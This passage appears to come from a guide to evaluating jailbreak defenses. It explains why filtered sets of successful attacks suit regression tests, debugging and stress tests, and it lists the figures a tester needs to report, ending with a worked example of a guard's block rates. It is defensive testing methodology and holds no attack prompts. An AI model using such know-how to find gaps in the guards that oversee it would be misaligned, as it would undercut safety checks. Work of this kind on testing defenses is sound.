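In a regression test, a developer reruns old jailbreaks after each change to check that none of them works again. The developer needs to know which attacks succeeded, so the percentage that did hardly matters. Each attack should be run several times, because one that succeeds 10% of the time will go undetected nine times out of ten with a single run and about a third of the time with ten runs.

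A set of only successful attacks is also useful for debugging. A developer who wants to know why a guard misses attacks should read the successful ones it missed, and a thousand refusals would make those harder to find.

Filtered sets also make good stress tests, in which a tester deliberately picks hard cases. A defense that fails a stress test has a real weakness. If several gates face the same working attacks on the same model, their block rates rank them correctly for those attacks. A good score doesn't measure the attack success rate in ordinary use, and the tester should report this limit.

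Anyone who publishes a percentage from a filtered set should report some other figures with it:

| What to report | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|
| The number of attempts and requests before filtering, including requests with no success | Calculate the undefended ASR and, for a gate, the residual ASR |
| The reference model, the date, the attacks and the rule for keeping an attempt | Judge whether the result applies to another model or attacker |
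| The grader and the share of kept attempts that people confirmed | Estimate how many attacks in the set never worked |
| The success rate when the kept attempts run again without the defense | Separate the effect of the defense from regression to the mean |
| The defense's results on a random sample of discarded attempts | Find new successes, and see whether the defense treats failed attacks differently |
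| The share of harmless requests that the defense blocks | Rule out a defense that blocks nearly everything |

A tester can report all of this in a short paragraph. For example, the tester might write that a guard blocked 270 of 300 jailbreaks that had each succeeded once on a named model in March. The 300 were all the successes from 12,000 attempts on 200 requests, and 80 of those requests had no successes. Human labelers confirmed 255 of the 300 as successes. Without the guard, 150 succeeded again on a rerun. The guard also blocked 40 of 200 randomly chosen failed attempts and 3 of 1,000 harmless requests.
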